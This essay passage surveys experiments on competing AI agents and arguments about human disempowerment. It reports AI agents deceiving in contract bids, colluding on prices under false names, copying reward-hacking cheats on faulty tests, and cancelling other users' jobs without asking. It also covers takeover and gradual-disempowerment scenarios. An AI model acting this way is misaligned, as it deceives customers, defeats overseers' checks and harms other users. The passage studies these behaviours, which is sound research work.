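This matters most for things that people can't easily change alone. One person can try a new phone but can't decide what a whole society will admire. Testing such norms requires many separate cultures, some of which fail. Hanson says that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and that an international elite now shares a single culture. Wealth, health and peace mean that cultures rarely die.

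His main evidence is falling birth rates. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* (2024), he predicts that populations will soon shrink and that innovation will then almost stop, after a little more than half a century's worth of progress at earlier rates. He thinks human-level AI or emulations, if they arrive in time, could prevent this by replacing the missing people.

Digital minds might also bring back strong selection among cultures. If they multiply until they earn only enough to survive, poverty and war could destroy badly adapted cultures, as they did in the past. Hanson counts this as a reason to let digital minds develop their own cultures, and he argues that keeping them under strict human control could prolong cultural drift.

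But a culture that adapts well isn't necessarily a good one. People may have fewer children because they prefer to live that way, even if their culture shrinks as a result. Hanson's remedy could also bring back the pressure that Alexander fears. Hanson answers that nothing unusual about our civilisation, such as open inquiry, will last unless it becomes part of a culture that can compete. This is probably right if competition continues, but it doesn't show that the benefits of open inquiry would outweigh its drawbacks for a society of digital minds.

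People can also correct mistakes without selection, as when scientists develop a better crop before a society starves. *Cultural Selection*, a book in the philosophy of biology, argues that we don't need selection to explain how cultures adapt, and stresses the role of human choices. But choices work best when people can see the results quickly. A farmer can judge a new crop after one harvest, while a new norm about family life may take generations to show its effects.

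Hanson himself has moved towards steering culture deliberately, which he proposes in *The End Of Culture* (2026). He rejects reviving cultural evolution by letting society collapse or breaking it into isolated pieces. Under his proposal, people would have to learn more about how culture works, build governments that are better at achieving their goals, and change the values that guide those governments. The last step is awkward, because people would have to choose their new values using the ones Hanson thinks have already drifted.

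## What happens when AI agents compete in experiments?

Since late 2024, researchers have put language models into simulated markets, games and shared workplaces to see which behaviour becomes common. These experiments are more direct evidence about AI agents than plankton, hens and peasant cultures. They are small and artificial, but researchers can repeat the same competition with one rule changed, which is impossible with history.

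### A market that nobody explains

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of selection. Twenty agents, all using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered hard multiplication and subtraction problems. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. Every agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the "accuracy" market, an agent lost 500 for each wrong answer. In the "token" market, there was no fine for mistakes, but an agent paid 1 unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

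The populations adapted even though the agents couldn't scheme, since they knew nothing about the money and remembered nothing from earlier rounds. After 25 rounds, averaged over ten runs, accuracy had risen from 37 to 94 percent in the accuracy market and fallen from 37 to 10 percent in the token market, where the average answer shrank from 309 to 160 tokens. Successful prompts in the token market had lines such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

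Wrong answers spread in the token market although nobody rewarded them. This model needs tokens to work through a sum, so prompts that save tokens also cause mistakes. In the Price equation, selection changes the average of any trait that varies together with fitness, whether or not the market rewards the trait itself.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a population without a market, removing two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent. With only ten runs, the rise could be chance, or the model may tend to make prompts more careful whenever it rewords them. If so, selection in the token market had to overcome a drift toward more careful prompts.

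The token market is a poor model of most businesses, because customers would soon abandon a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten. It is a better model of work that nobody checks. The agents never traded or talked with each other, and they all used the same AI model for one kind of task. The experiment is good evidence that selection can change AI agents without anyone intending it, but it gives little idea of how strong the effect would be in a real economy.

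### Competing for an audience

Customers often choose between products they can't check. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions for every product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In one variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. They then compared the trained models with the originals.

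With the second method, Llama won about 56 percent of its sales contests against its untrained self, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3 to 2.6 percent. Qwen won about 57.5 percent of its social media contests, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. El and Zou report these as relative increases of 14 and 189 percent, which is correct but makes them sound larger than they are. Misconduct rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of misconduct, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent of posts although the posts became more popular.

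The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. The rise in misconduct was less consistent. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of by short biographies, misrepresentation and populist language still increased, but election disinformation stayed the same on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The effect of competition on honesty seems to depend on what the audience likes.

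The simulated audience couldn't look anything up, and El and Zou accept that real users might punish invented facts. Both versions came from the same model, so the training involved no rival, and a monopolist who trained a model to please its customers might get a similar result.

More recent experiments put agents in direct competition. *Toolflation* (2026), a study of markets for software tools, let sellers' agents rewrite the listings that buyers' agents read. The study used neutral instructions and models that companies had already released. With every seller model, the rewritten listings promised more kinds of data than the vendors' originals.

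In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on their results. When the rules didn't mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 percent, and a measure of how often it deceived rose from 0.64 to 0.78. It already deceived often when it was mostly losing, so more frequent deception probably explains only part of its success. Its lies may also have become more convincing, or its bids may have improved in other ways.

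### Sellers that set prices

Agents that set prices sometimes compete too hard and sometimes don't compete at all. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), sellers undercut each other until they were selling below cost. Tian (2026) found the opposite in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*. A language model read the records of many simulated markets and repeatedly improved the general advice that all the pricing agents shared. Tian forbade the model to put secret messages in the advice, but the agents still learned to keep prices high together.

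*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a test by the safety-testing company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other under false names. The models began to coordinate prices once they learned they would compete on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, \$11,182. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had also formed a cartel in an earlier contest.

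GPT-5.6 Sol behaved like a fish farmer who wants everyone else to sign the filter pact. Unlike the filter pact, though, the sellers' pact harmed the public, so breaking it helped customers. Real sellers would also have had to worry about a competition authority, which the simulated street lacked.

### Does cooperation survive selection?

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether generosity could spread among AI agents, using models that are now two years old. Twelve agents met in random pairs, and one agent in each pair could give any part of its resources to the other, who received double that amount. No two agents met twice, so giving could benefit the giver only through reputation. The giver could see what its partner had last given, what that partner's previous partner had given, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds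 the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents developed cooperation in three of their five runs. GPT-4o agents became poorer over the generations in all five, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents made some progress but tended to lose it. In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 percent of its resources, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the other two. This looks like the kind of threshold expected in repeated games, although five runs are too few to locate it.

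Vallinder and Hughes also let agents punish a partner by paying to destroy twice that amount of the partner's wealth. This option seemed to help the Claude agents, which used it in only 0.06 percent of encounters. The Gemini agents used it in 14 percent and ended up much poorer.

It is unclear how much of this was due to selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each population may have drifted in the direction its model tends to shift advice when rewriting it. The agents also knew that only the best half would survive, so they could plan for it. Pilgrim and colleagues added their random-removal population partly to avoid the first problem, and kept their agents unaware of the selection to avoid the second.

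Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the trading example earlier. Their main tournaments had 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies, such as copying the opponent's last move, and two copies each of a Google model and an OpenAI model. After each of the first four phases, strategies that had scored well gained copies at the expense of the others. The players knew the chance that a match would end after each round. With the newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, the results were:

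| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Final copies of Gemini | Final copies of GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 85 percent | 88 percent | 2 | 3 |
| 25 percent | 77 percent | 87 percent | 2 | 2 |
| 75 percent | 2 percent | 96 percent | 16 | 0 |

When the chance of another round fell to 25 percent, below the 50 percent needed to sustain cooperation with these payoffs, Gemini stopped cooperating. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and was extinct by the third phase. Gemini survived alongside only one other strategy, which cheats first and then copies its opponent. A population like that earns about 1 point per player per round, compared with 3 under mutual cooperation, so selection had favoured players that made the whole group poorer.

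Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. Rounding to whole numbers of copies could also erase small advantages. In the 25 percent tournament, for example, the population didn't change at all. The collapse at 75 percent is too large for rounding to explain, but it comes from a single run with small models that newer ones have replaced.

### Do competitors become alike?

Millidge and Alexander disagree about whether competition makes agents alike. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) looked at a similar question in Core War, a 1980s game in which small programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. In each round, the researchers evolved a new program to beat the winners of earlier rounds, using changes proposed by a language model, GPT-4.1 mini. They ran this process 96 times from different starting programs and tested the results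 against 317 human-written programs.

Over the rounds, the programs became more generally capable, and programs from separate runs began to behave more alike, though their code stayed as varied as before. This convergence in behaviour was weak and showed up only across many runs. If the trend continued, full convergence would take an enormous number of rounds.

The Core War programs behaved similarly despite having different code. Christiano's argument about patience would predict roughly the same of agents with different ultimate goals. Rivals might not be able to tell such agents apart until the race was over. The comparison is loose, since Core War programs have no goals to postpone.

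In many contests, variety might survive because the strategies form a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, so none can win for good. But when Kumar and colleagues made new programs face the last ten winners instead of only the latest one, the number of these circles fell by 77 percent. This kind of variety might therefore be less common among AI agents with long records of past rivals.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents which keep exploiting each other's weaknesses could develop new abilities without limit, in ways nobody can predict. In Core War, behaviour changed more slowly as the rounds went on. This was partly due to the experiment's design, since each new winner made less difference as the list of past opponents grew.

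Agents copied from one model start out alike, which can be a handicap. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine identical agents choosing between two services, one able to do six jobs and the other two. When the agents learn that the larger service is working again, they could all draw the same conclusion and choose it. They would then complete six jobs and leave the smaller service idle. If each agent instead chose the larger service with a probability of 81 percent, they would complete 7.3 jobs on average. Better evidence doesn't solve this problem, because each agent's choice is reasonable unless all the others make it too.

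### Copying a teammate's cheat

A behaviour can also spread because agents see others do it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, fixing the design and predictions of each in advance. The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to use tricks to pass a test and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost certainly cheated.

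Agents using gpt-5.6-luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated 7 percent of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats only partly deterred other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that a rejected cheat still shows agents how to cheat, even though it doesn't give them the permission that an accepted one does. The agents also had no honest way to pass these tasks.

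Warnings worked better if they came early. When a record contained one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. In a separate experiment, once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheat in each network. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On another problem, cheating didn't spread to any of the 3,055 agents.

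Models also differed in their resistance to cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so resistance may depend on the task as well as the model. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the experiments are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

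### Many agents against one

Agents can do badly together even if none of them cheats. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served several people with a team of agents that each served one person. The study tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family in 77 scenarios where people shared a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking.

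When up to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, one Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64 percent of the best possible result. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent if they could message each other and 7 percent if they couldn't. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from 4 to 16, the share that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent.

GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without asking, on average about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually had better total results, so an owner who chose agents by total results might end up with ones that interfere with other users' jobs.

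Being able to message each other didn't always help the agents. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that shared only notes and a calendar got 81 percent of urgent patients seen in time without abandoning the patients they displaced, compared with 70 percent for agents that could also send messages. In the group orders, requests were nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read them before ordering only about half to two thirds of the time. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent succeeded. When they reran the orders without that block, 45 percent succeeded.

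The single agent and the teams are an imperfect model of a singleton and a multipolar world, because the single agent received everyone's requests and was trying to serve them all, which a real singleton might not do. Some teams also overtook the single agent when they had better rules. Clear instructions to book urgent patients the same day raised the success of the Opus 5 teams from about 70 to 95 percent. The single agent reached 84 percent, but it didn't get the same instructions.

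Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that teams could be less safe than single agents even when every agent had the same goal. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below \$1,000 per patient, which was impossible with the data provided. The researchers compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model.

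With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With the weaker Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point. But when the agents had to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, about 3 points. A company therefore can't tell how safe a team will be just by testing one of its members, or by testing the team on a different job.

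Agents in teams tended to focus on their own part of the program. They were less likely to test the whole thing, to notice that it would miss sick patients, or to fix the problem if they did notice. Statistically, these three differences explained 84 percent of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, but less on the news task. The AI that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to quote evidence for them.

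Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety document with one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and authorized to change anyone's work. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so teams of other companies' models might need something different.

### Selection, imitation and strategy

How long any of these changes would last depends on what caused it. Gemini cheated in the short matches as a strategic response to the rules. The same model cooperated 85 percent of the time when matches were long, so changing the rules was enough to change its behaviour. The vending agents' price deals were probably also a response to the rules. This kind of behaviour matters for the distant future mainly if the rules stay bad, or if selection multiplies the agents that respond most ruthlessly, as it did in Payne and Alloui-Cros's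 tournament.

The cheating in Vaid's teams spread by imitation. Imitation can be much faster than selection because nobody has to go bankrupt first. It can also spread behaviour that brings no reward, as happened with the rejected cheats. But the copied behaviour may also fade quickly. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent of the time for those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. The habit could last much longer if companies trained new models on records of the cheating, which Vaid leaves as an open question.

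Selection bears most directly on long-run value because it changes what later agents inherit. In the token market, it changed the prompts that new agents received. El and Zou's training changed the models themselves by selecting among messages instead of agents. Vallinder and Hughes's results mix all three processes, since their agents planned ahead, learned from the survivors and faced elimination.

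The coordination failures in *Worse Together* and *Aligning AI Teams* don't fit any of these categories, because the agents didn't gain from them or pass them on. The failures still matter for the long run if Alexander is right to rely on coordination, because these agents coordinated badly until someone gave them a leader, clear instructions or a rule that the system enforced.

None of the experiments has tested Bostrom's main fear directly. Researchers measured accuracy, honesty, safety and cooperation, all of which are useful to somebody. They didn't give some agents a harmless but slightly costly trait, such as a taste for music, and measure how quickly those agents fell behind. The token market is a poor guide to that case because the average answer at the start cost about three times what it earned. If a taste for music cost an agent only 1 percent of its income, 25 rounds would probably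 be far too few to show any effect.

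## Would humans keep a share?

The agents in these experiments competed under rules that people set from outside. In a real multipolar world, people would be competitors too. They would start out owning nearly everything and running every government, but AI agents would work faster, cost less and soon outnumber them. If people could keep even a small share of wealth and power, that share might protect them from AIs that don't care about them.

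### Are people safer among many AIs?

In their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that people would probably be safer among many superintelligent AIs than under one. Suppose every new AI has a 10 percent chance of having values that suit humanity. If a single AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome, but if many survive, about a tenth of them will take our side. Even with few allies, people might gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. The main drawback is that AIs might fight long wars in which humanity could become a "civilian casualty".

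A sure tenth of the future is far better than a 10 percent chance of all of it for someone who mainly wants humanity to survive, because survival needs much less than a tenth. But the two are worth the same on average to someone who wants as many good lives as possible.

The thought experiment also treats each AI as an independent draw, which gives a 65 percent chance that at least one of ten AIs is on our side. But if every AI had the same flaws, having ten would be no safer than having one. Companies train their models on similar data with similar methods, so a flaw in one may well appear in the others.

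AIs might also bargain only with each other. Small states have influence when larger ones need their votes, ports or soldiers, and humans might have influence for the same reason. Suppose three AIs hold 45, 25 and 20 percent of all power, and humans hold 10. The largest AI and the other two combined are evenly matched, so both sides have a reason to offer humans something for their help. If the three AIs hold 30 percent each, any two of them outweigh the third AI and humans combined, so they don't need human help.

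The argument also assumes that several AIs survive. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the first powerful AI tries to disable the second. It succeeds if it can prepare its attack in less time than the second AI's lag behind it plus the time the second AI needs to prepare a defence. If the attack takes 30 days to prepare, the lag is 15 days and the defence takes 3, the second AI is ready after 18 days and survives. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to take less time than either the defence or the lag, so their model implies that the safer outcome, in which the second AI survives, is less likely.

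### Do slightly wrong values matter less when power is shared?

Many people who worry about AI think human values are fragile, an idea that goes back to Yudkowsky. If a very capable agent remakes the world to suit values slightly different from ours, the result may contain almost nothing we care about. For example, an AI that valued friendly conversation but not the experience of having one might fill the world with chatting programs that feel nothing.

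It is hard to say why this would matter less if many AIs shared power. If they divide up the universe and each remakes its own part, we may get paper clips in one region and staples in another, which is no better for us than paper clips everywhere. Having more AIs makes it more likely that one of them shares our values, but that helps little if the match has to be exact. Rivals might also help by keeping each AI from pursuing its goals to extremes, but it is hard to find a concrete example in which this saves something people value.

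Dividing power among many AIs helps humans more while humans still hold some of it. An AI that joins 19 others to overthrow humanity can expect perhaps a twentieth of the gains, which makes a tolerable life under human laws more attractive. An AI with a slightly muddled idea of honesty will also behave much like an honest one as long as customers, courts and competitors limit what it can do.

### What would happen to wages?

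In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares workers to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s, after cars and tractors had replaced them for most work. Horses could still pull ploughs, but the work was often worth less than the cost of keeping them. If machines can do every job and their owners can copy them cheaply, human wages will fall to roughly what a machine costs, which might not be enough to live on.

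Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do all work but computing power is limited. Let $\alpha$ be the computing power needed to match an hour of a person's work, and $A$ the value of what one unit of computing power could produce elsewhere. In the long run, the person's hourly wage $W$ has a ceiling:

$$W\le A\alpha.$$

If an AI can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work using computing power that could otherwise produce \$3 worth of goods, no employer will pay a bookkeeper more than \$3 an hour.

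Restrepo doesn't expect machines to do everything. Continued growth requires more and more "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, so the economy eventually automates all of it. Some "supplementary" work, such as crafts or hospitality, may stay with humans. In the model, employers leave such work to people only because so many are available that their wages are too low to justify using a machine, though Fortune (2026) reports the result as good news of a kind, since most jobs may not be important enough to automate.

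Because wages have a ceiling and computing power keeps growing, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to $10^{18}$ operations a second, or about $8\times10^{27}$ for eight billion people. The world's computers can perform about $10^{21}$. If they reached $10^{30}$, and needed as much computing as a brain to match a person, wages would be less than 1 percent of all income.

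Restrepo still expects average wages to end up higher than they were before AI could do all work. That forecast depends on computing power staying equally productive no matter how much of it there is. Hanson's model is less favorable to workers, because machine wages in it keep falling with the price of computers. Even a wage that buys plenty of manufactured goods might not buy enough food if the machines' owners bid up the price of land and energy.

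### Could people live on their investments?

Unlike the horses that machines replaced, people can own capital. In Bostrom's scenario, all income goes to the owners of capital once machines do all the work, so people with substantial investments become very rich. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most humans to retire and live on their investments while ems (emulated human minds) do the work. People without savings, insurance or charity to rely on could starve.

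The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) why capital would earn so much. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. In the past, accumulating capital therefore made each extra tool less profitable and each worker more valuable. Robots that can use the hammers remove this limit. Owners of capital, who have historically received 20 to 40 percent of income in developed countries, would then eventually receive nearly all of it.

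Humans won't necessarily keep their share of the capital. Suppose they own half of it, AI-run firms with no human shareholders own the rest, and both earn 20 percent a year. If the firms reinvest everything and humans spend a quarter of their return, the firms' wealth grows by 20 percent a year and human wealth by 15 percent, so the human share shrinks.

| Years | Humans' share of all capital | Humans' yearly income compared with the start |
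|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | the same |
| 20 | 30 percent | 16 times as much |
| 50 | 11 percent | about 1,080 times as much |
| 100 | 1.4 percent | about 1.2 million times as much |

If growth could last that long, humans would become extremely rich but would lose nearly all their influence over what the economy produces. If they instead kept their spending at its first-year level, their share would never fall below about 43 percent.

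Income is also a poor guide to what people could afford if some necessities, such as land, can't become more plentiful. If everyone spent the same fraction of their wealth on land, humans could buy only 1.4 percent of it after 100 years, even with a million times their original income. People who already owned land could refuse to sell, unless taxes based on its new value forced them to.

Most people also own much less than the average. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. After full automation, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same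 rate and earned the same return. Because some people would save more than others, it would probably keep rising. The highest income figure ever recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to equip their workers with foreign machines and methods.

Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep global tax on capital could stop inequality from becoming extreme. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), by the economist Brian Albrecht in Economic Forces, separates this conclusion from their claim that labour's share will go to zero, and the conclusion does need its own defence. Trammell and Patel admit that the tax would be hard to collect, because robot factories can go anywhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and starts putting all new money into the one with lower taxes. Having twice as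 much there as in the other country would take about a decade at a 5 percent return, but less than a year at 100 percent.

### Would property rights hold?

All of these calculations assume that the law will keep protecting what humans own, and that assumption matters a great deal. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi complains that people who make economic arguments about AI often leave their key assumptions unstated.

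Hanson compares humans in an em economy to retirees today. Workers could vote to take retirees' savings, but they rarely try, partly because the same laws protect their own savings. Ems might hesitate to rob humans if doing so would weaken the laws and contracts that ems use among themselves.

Hanson's argument is a reason for hope, but its comparison of humans to retirees is optimistic. Workers love their parents and expect to retire one day, whereas no AI expects to become human. Laws can also protect one group's property and not another's, as when European settlers enforced contracts among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived on it. The argument works best if humans and AIs own shares in the same companies and use the same courts, because it would then be hard to rob one group without alarming the other.

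People who lost their savings would also have less to fall back on. Today they can usually go back to work, but they couldn't if their labour were worth almost nothing.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if nobody needed human workers, because power can also come from being able to destroy things. People who could do serious damage might still get a say in how the government shares out wealth. But a government with robotic police and soldiers would have good reason to take away people's ability to do damage, and AI might make this easier.

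### Losing influence without a takeover

Humans could lose influence even if nobody took their property. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a "production web" of companies that gradually stop needing people. Companies buy software to assist their managers, then replace the managers with it, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. The most automated companies increasingly trade with each other, until mines, builders, factories and utilities form a network that can run without anyone outside it.

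For a while, people benefit from cheap goods and generous retirement packages, so it is hard to persuade a court that anyone has been harmed. By the time people are sure that the companies aren't acting in their interests, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up or ruin things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

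Critch tells the story in several ways. Engineers may lose their jobs before managers do, or banks may automate to keep up with their customers while countries relax their rules to attract business. Each version ends the same way because competition keeps pushing in the same direction. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person soon catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI might therefore change very little.

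Readers objected that the AIs in the story must be badly aligned, because an AI that served a company's shareholders would not let the oxygen they need run out. Critch replied that boards would at first meet regularly to check on their AIs, but would stop because rivals that skipped the meetings could move faster. Every board would wish that the others would slow down. One critic answered that an AI that keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board wants is a textbook case of misalignment. Another pointed out that a few governments control a large part of the world economy and have regulated companies over much smaller dangers than extinction, and argued that honest AI advisers would warn those governments in time.

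The critics seem right to doubt the story's ending, which requires either AIs that conceal a deadly shortage or governments that ignore it. Their objections are weaker against the middle of the story, when people are comfortable but no longer in charge.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this middle stage could become permanent. People influence the economy and the state by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because neither can run without them. Companies need workers, who then spend their wages as customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Even an ideology can't spread for long if it destroys the communities that believe in it. If AIs do the work, generate the tax revenue, staff the police and spread the ideas, all of these limits weaken together.

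Their evidence includes "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is an exception, but it was already a democracy when it found oil. It shows that good institutions can survive a windfall, but not that they would develop where the state had never needed its people.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off but lose influence, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The humans in the table are disempowered only in the relative sense. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about culture, noting that many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and larger audiences than ever, while their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

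Fixing one problem can make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer have to fear poverty as long as the payments continue. But they rely for that income on a government that no longer needs them.

AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* objects that no known case of destructive competition has threatened humanity's existence, and that AI could also help competitors avoid it. That record is less reassuring than it sounds, because every past economy and state needed people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios also assume AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stopped while important jobs still required humans, people would keep much of their bargaining power.

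### Everyone, or everyone but a few?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson makes the most detailed case against the argument of Kulveit's group. He agrees that human wages may vanish, but says the income would then go to the owners of capital, who are human. These owners could have AIs invest for them, so competition gives AIs no reason to own anything themselves. If AIs did earn wages, rapid copying might push those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax anything left over.

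Davidson expects human customers to keep culture in check too. They would see that AI entertainment had ruined some people's lives, and would copy people who were flourishing. He also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would compete so hard that they all lost control, especially if honest AIs warned them. He guesses that such a loss of control is about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among humans.

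Defenders of the paper reply that customers' wishes come partly from the culture around them, so whoever produces that culture can change what people want to buy. Anonymous social media accounts run by people with very little money already influence some of the richest people in the world. Formal ownership may not give humans much control either. Britain collects taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. AIs could end up managing human wealth in much the same way.

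Another reader thought the royal example supported the other side. British kings noticed they were losing power, since Parliament's supporters beheaded one and drove out another. If AIs had to take power like that, it would look much more like an ordinary takeover than a gradual loss of influence.

Davidson's argument seems strong against the claim that every human would lose control while AIs faithfully did what their owners asked. But people who own almost nothing can take little comfort from it, because he accepts that competition could leave power with a few owners, executives and officials, even if none of them tried to seize it. That would be a loss for nearly everyone under the share standard.

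Davidson also thinks people could wait and respond to these problems as they appear, with help from better AI. A slow decline leaves time to act, but it may be hard to recognise while people still have the power to reverse it. After 20 years in the example, humans still own 30 percent of all capital and earn 16 times as much as they did at the start, so many of them might not see a problem.

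## Does accumulated content matter more than general problem-solving ability?

The fear that humans will slowly lose ground to many AI-run firms assumes that no single AI outgrows everyone else first. Whether one does depends partly on what makes a thinking system powerful. It might be *content*, meaning accumulated specific knowledge, skills, data and tools. If useful content is too vast for any agent to build alone, agents will buy and copy it from each other, and many may stay roughly level. Or it might be *architecture*, the general design of the system that learns and uses the content. If a few discoveries about architecture can make an AI much better at learning everything, the first AI to get them might learn the rest by itself and pull far ahead.

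In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that accumulated content matters more than architecture, and Yudkowsky argued the opposite. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI's sudden, runaway growth.

### Lenat's lesson

The argument was partly about the career of the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. His early-1980s program Eurisko searched for new ideas using rules of thumb, which it could also revise. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, but he thought it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Lenat concluded instead that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, a view Hanson summed up as "architecture is overrated".

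Lenat's next project, Cyc, was an attempt to fix that by hand. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) planned to spend a decade entering facts and rules of thumb into a computer, including facts too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. They argued that "the more we know, the more we can learn", because people usually learn a new thing by noting how it differs from something similar they already know. A person adding a rule to a large system will often find an existing one close enough to copy and edit, which seldom happens in a system with only a couple of hundred rules.

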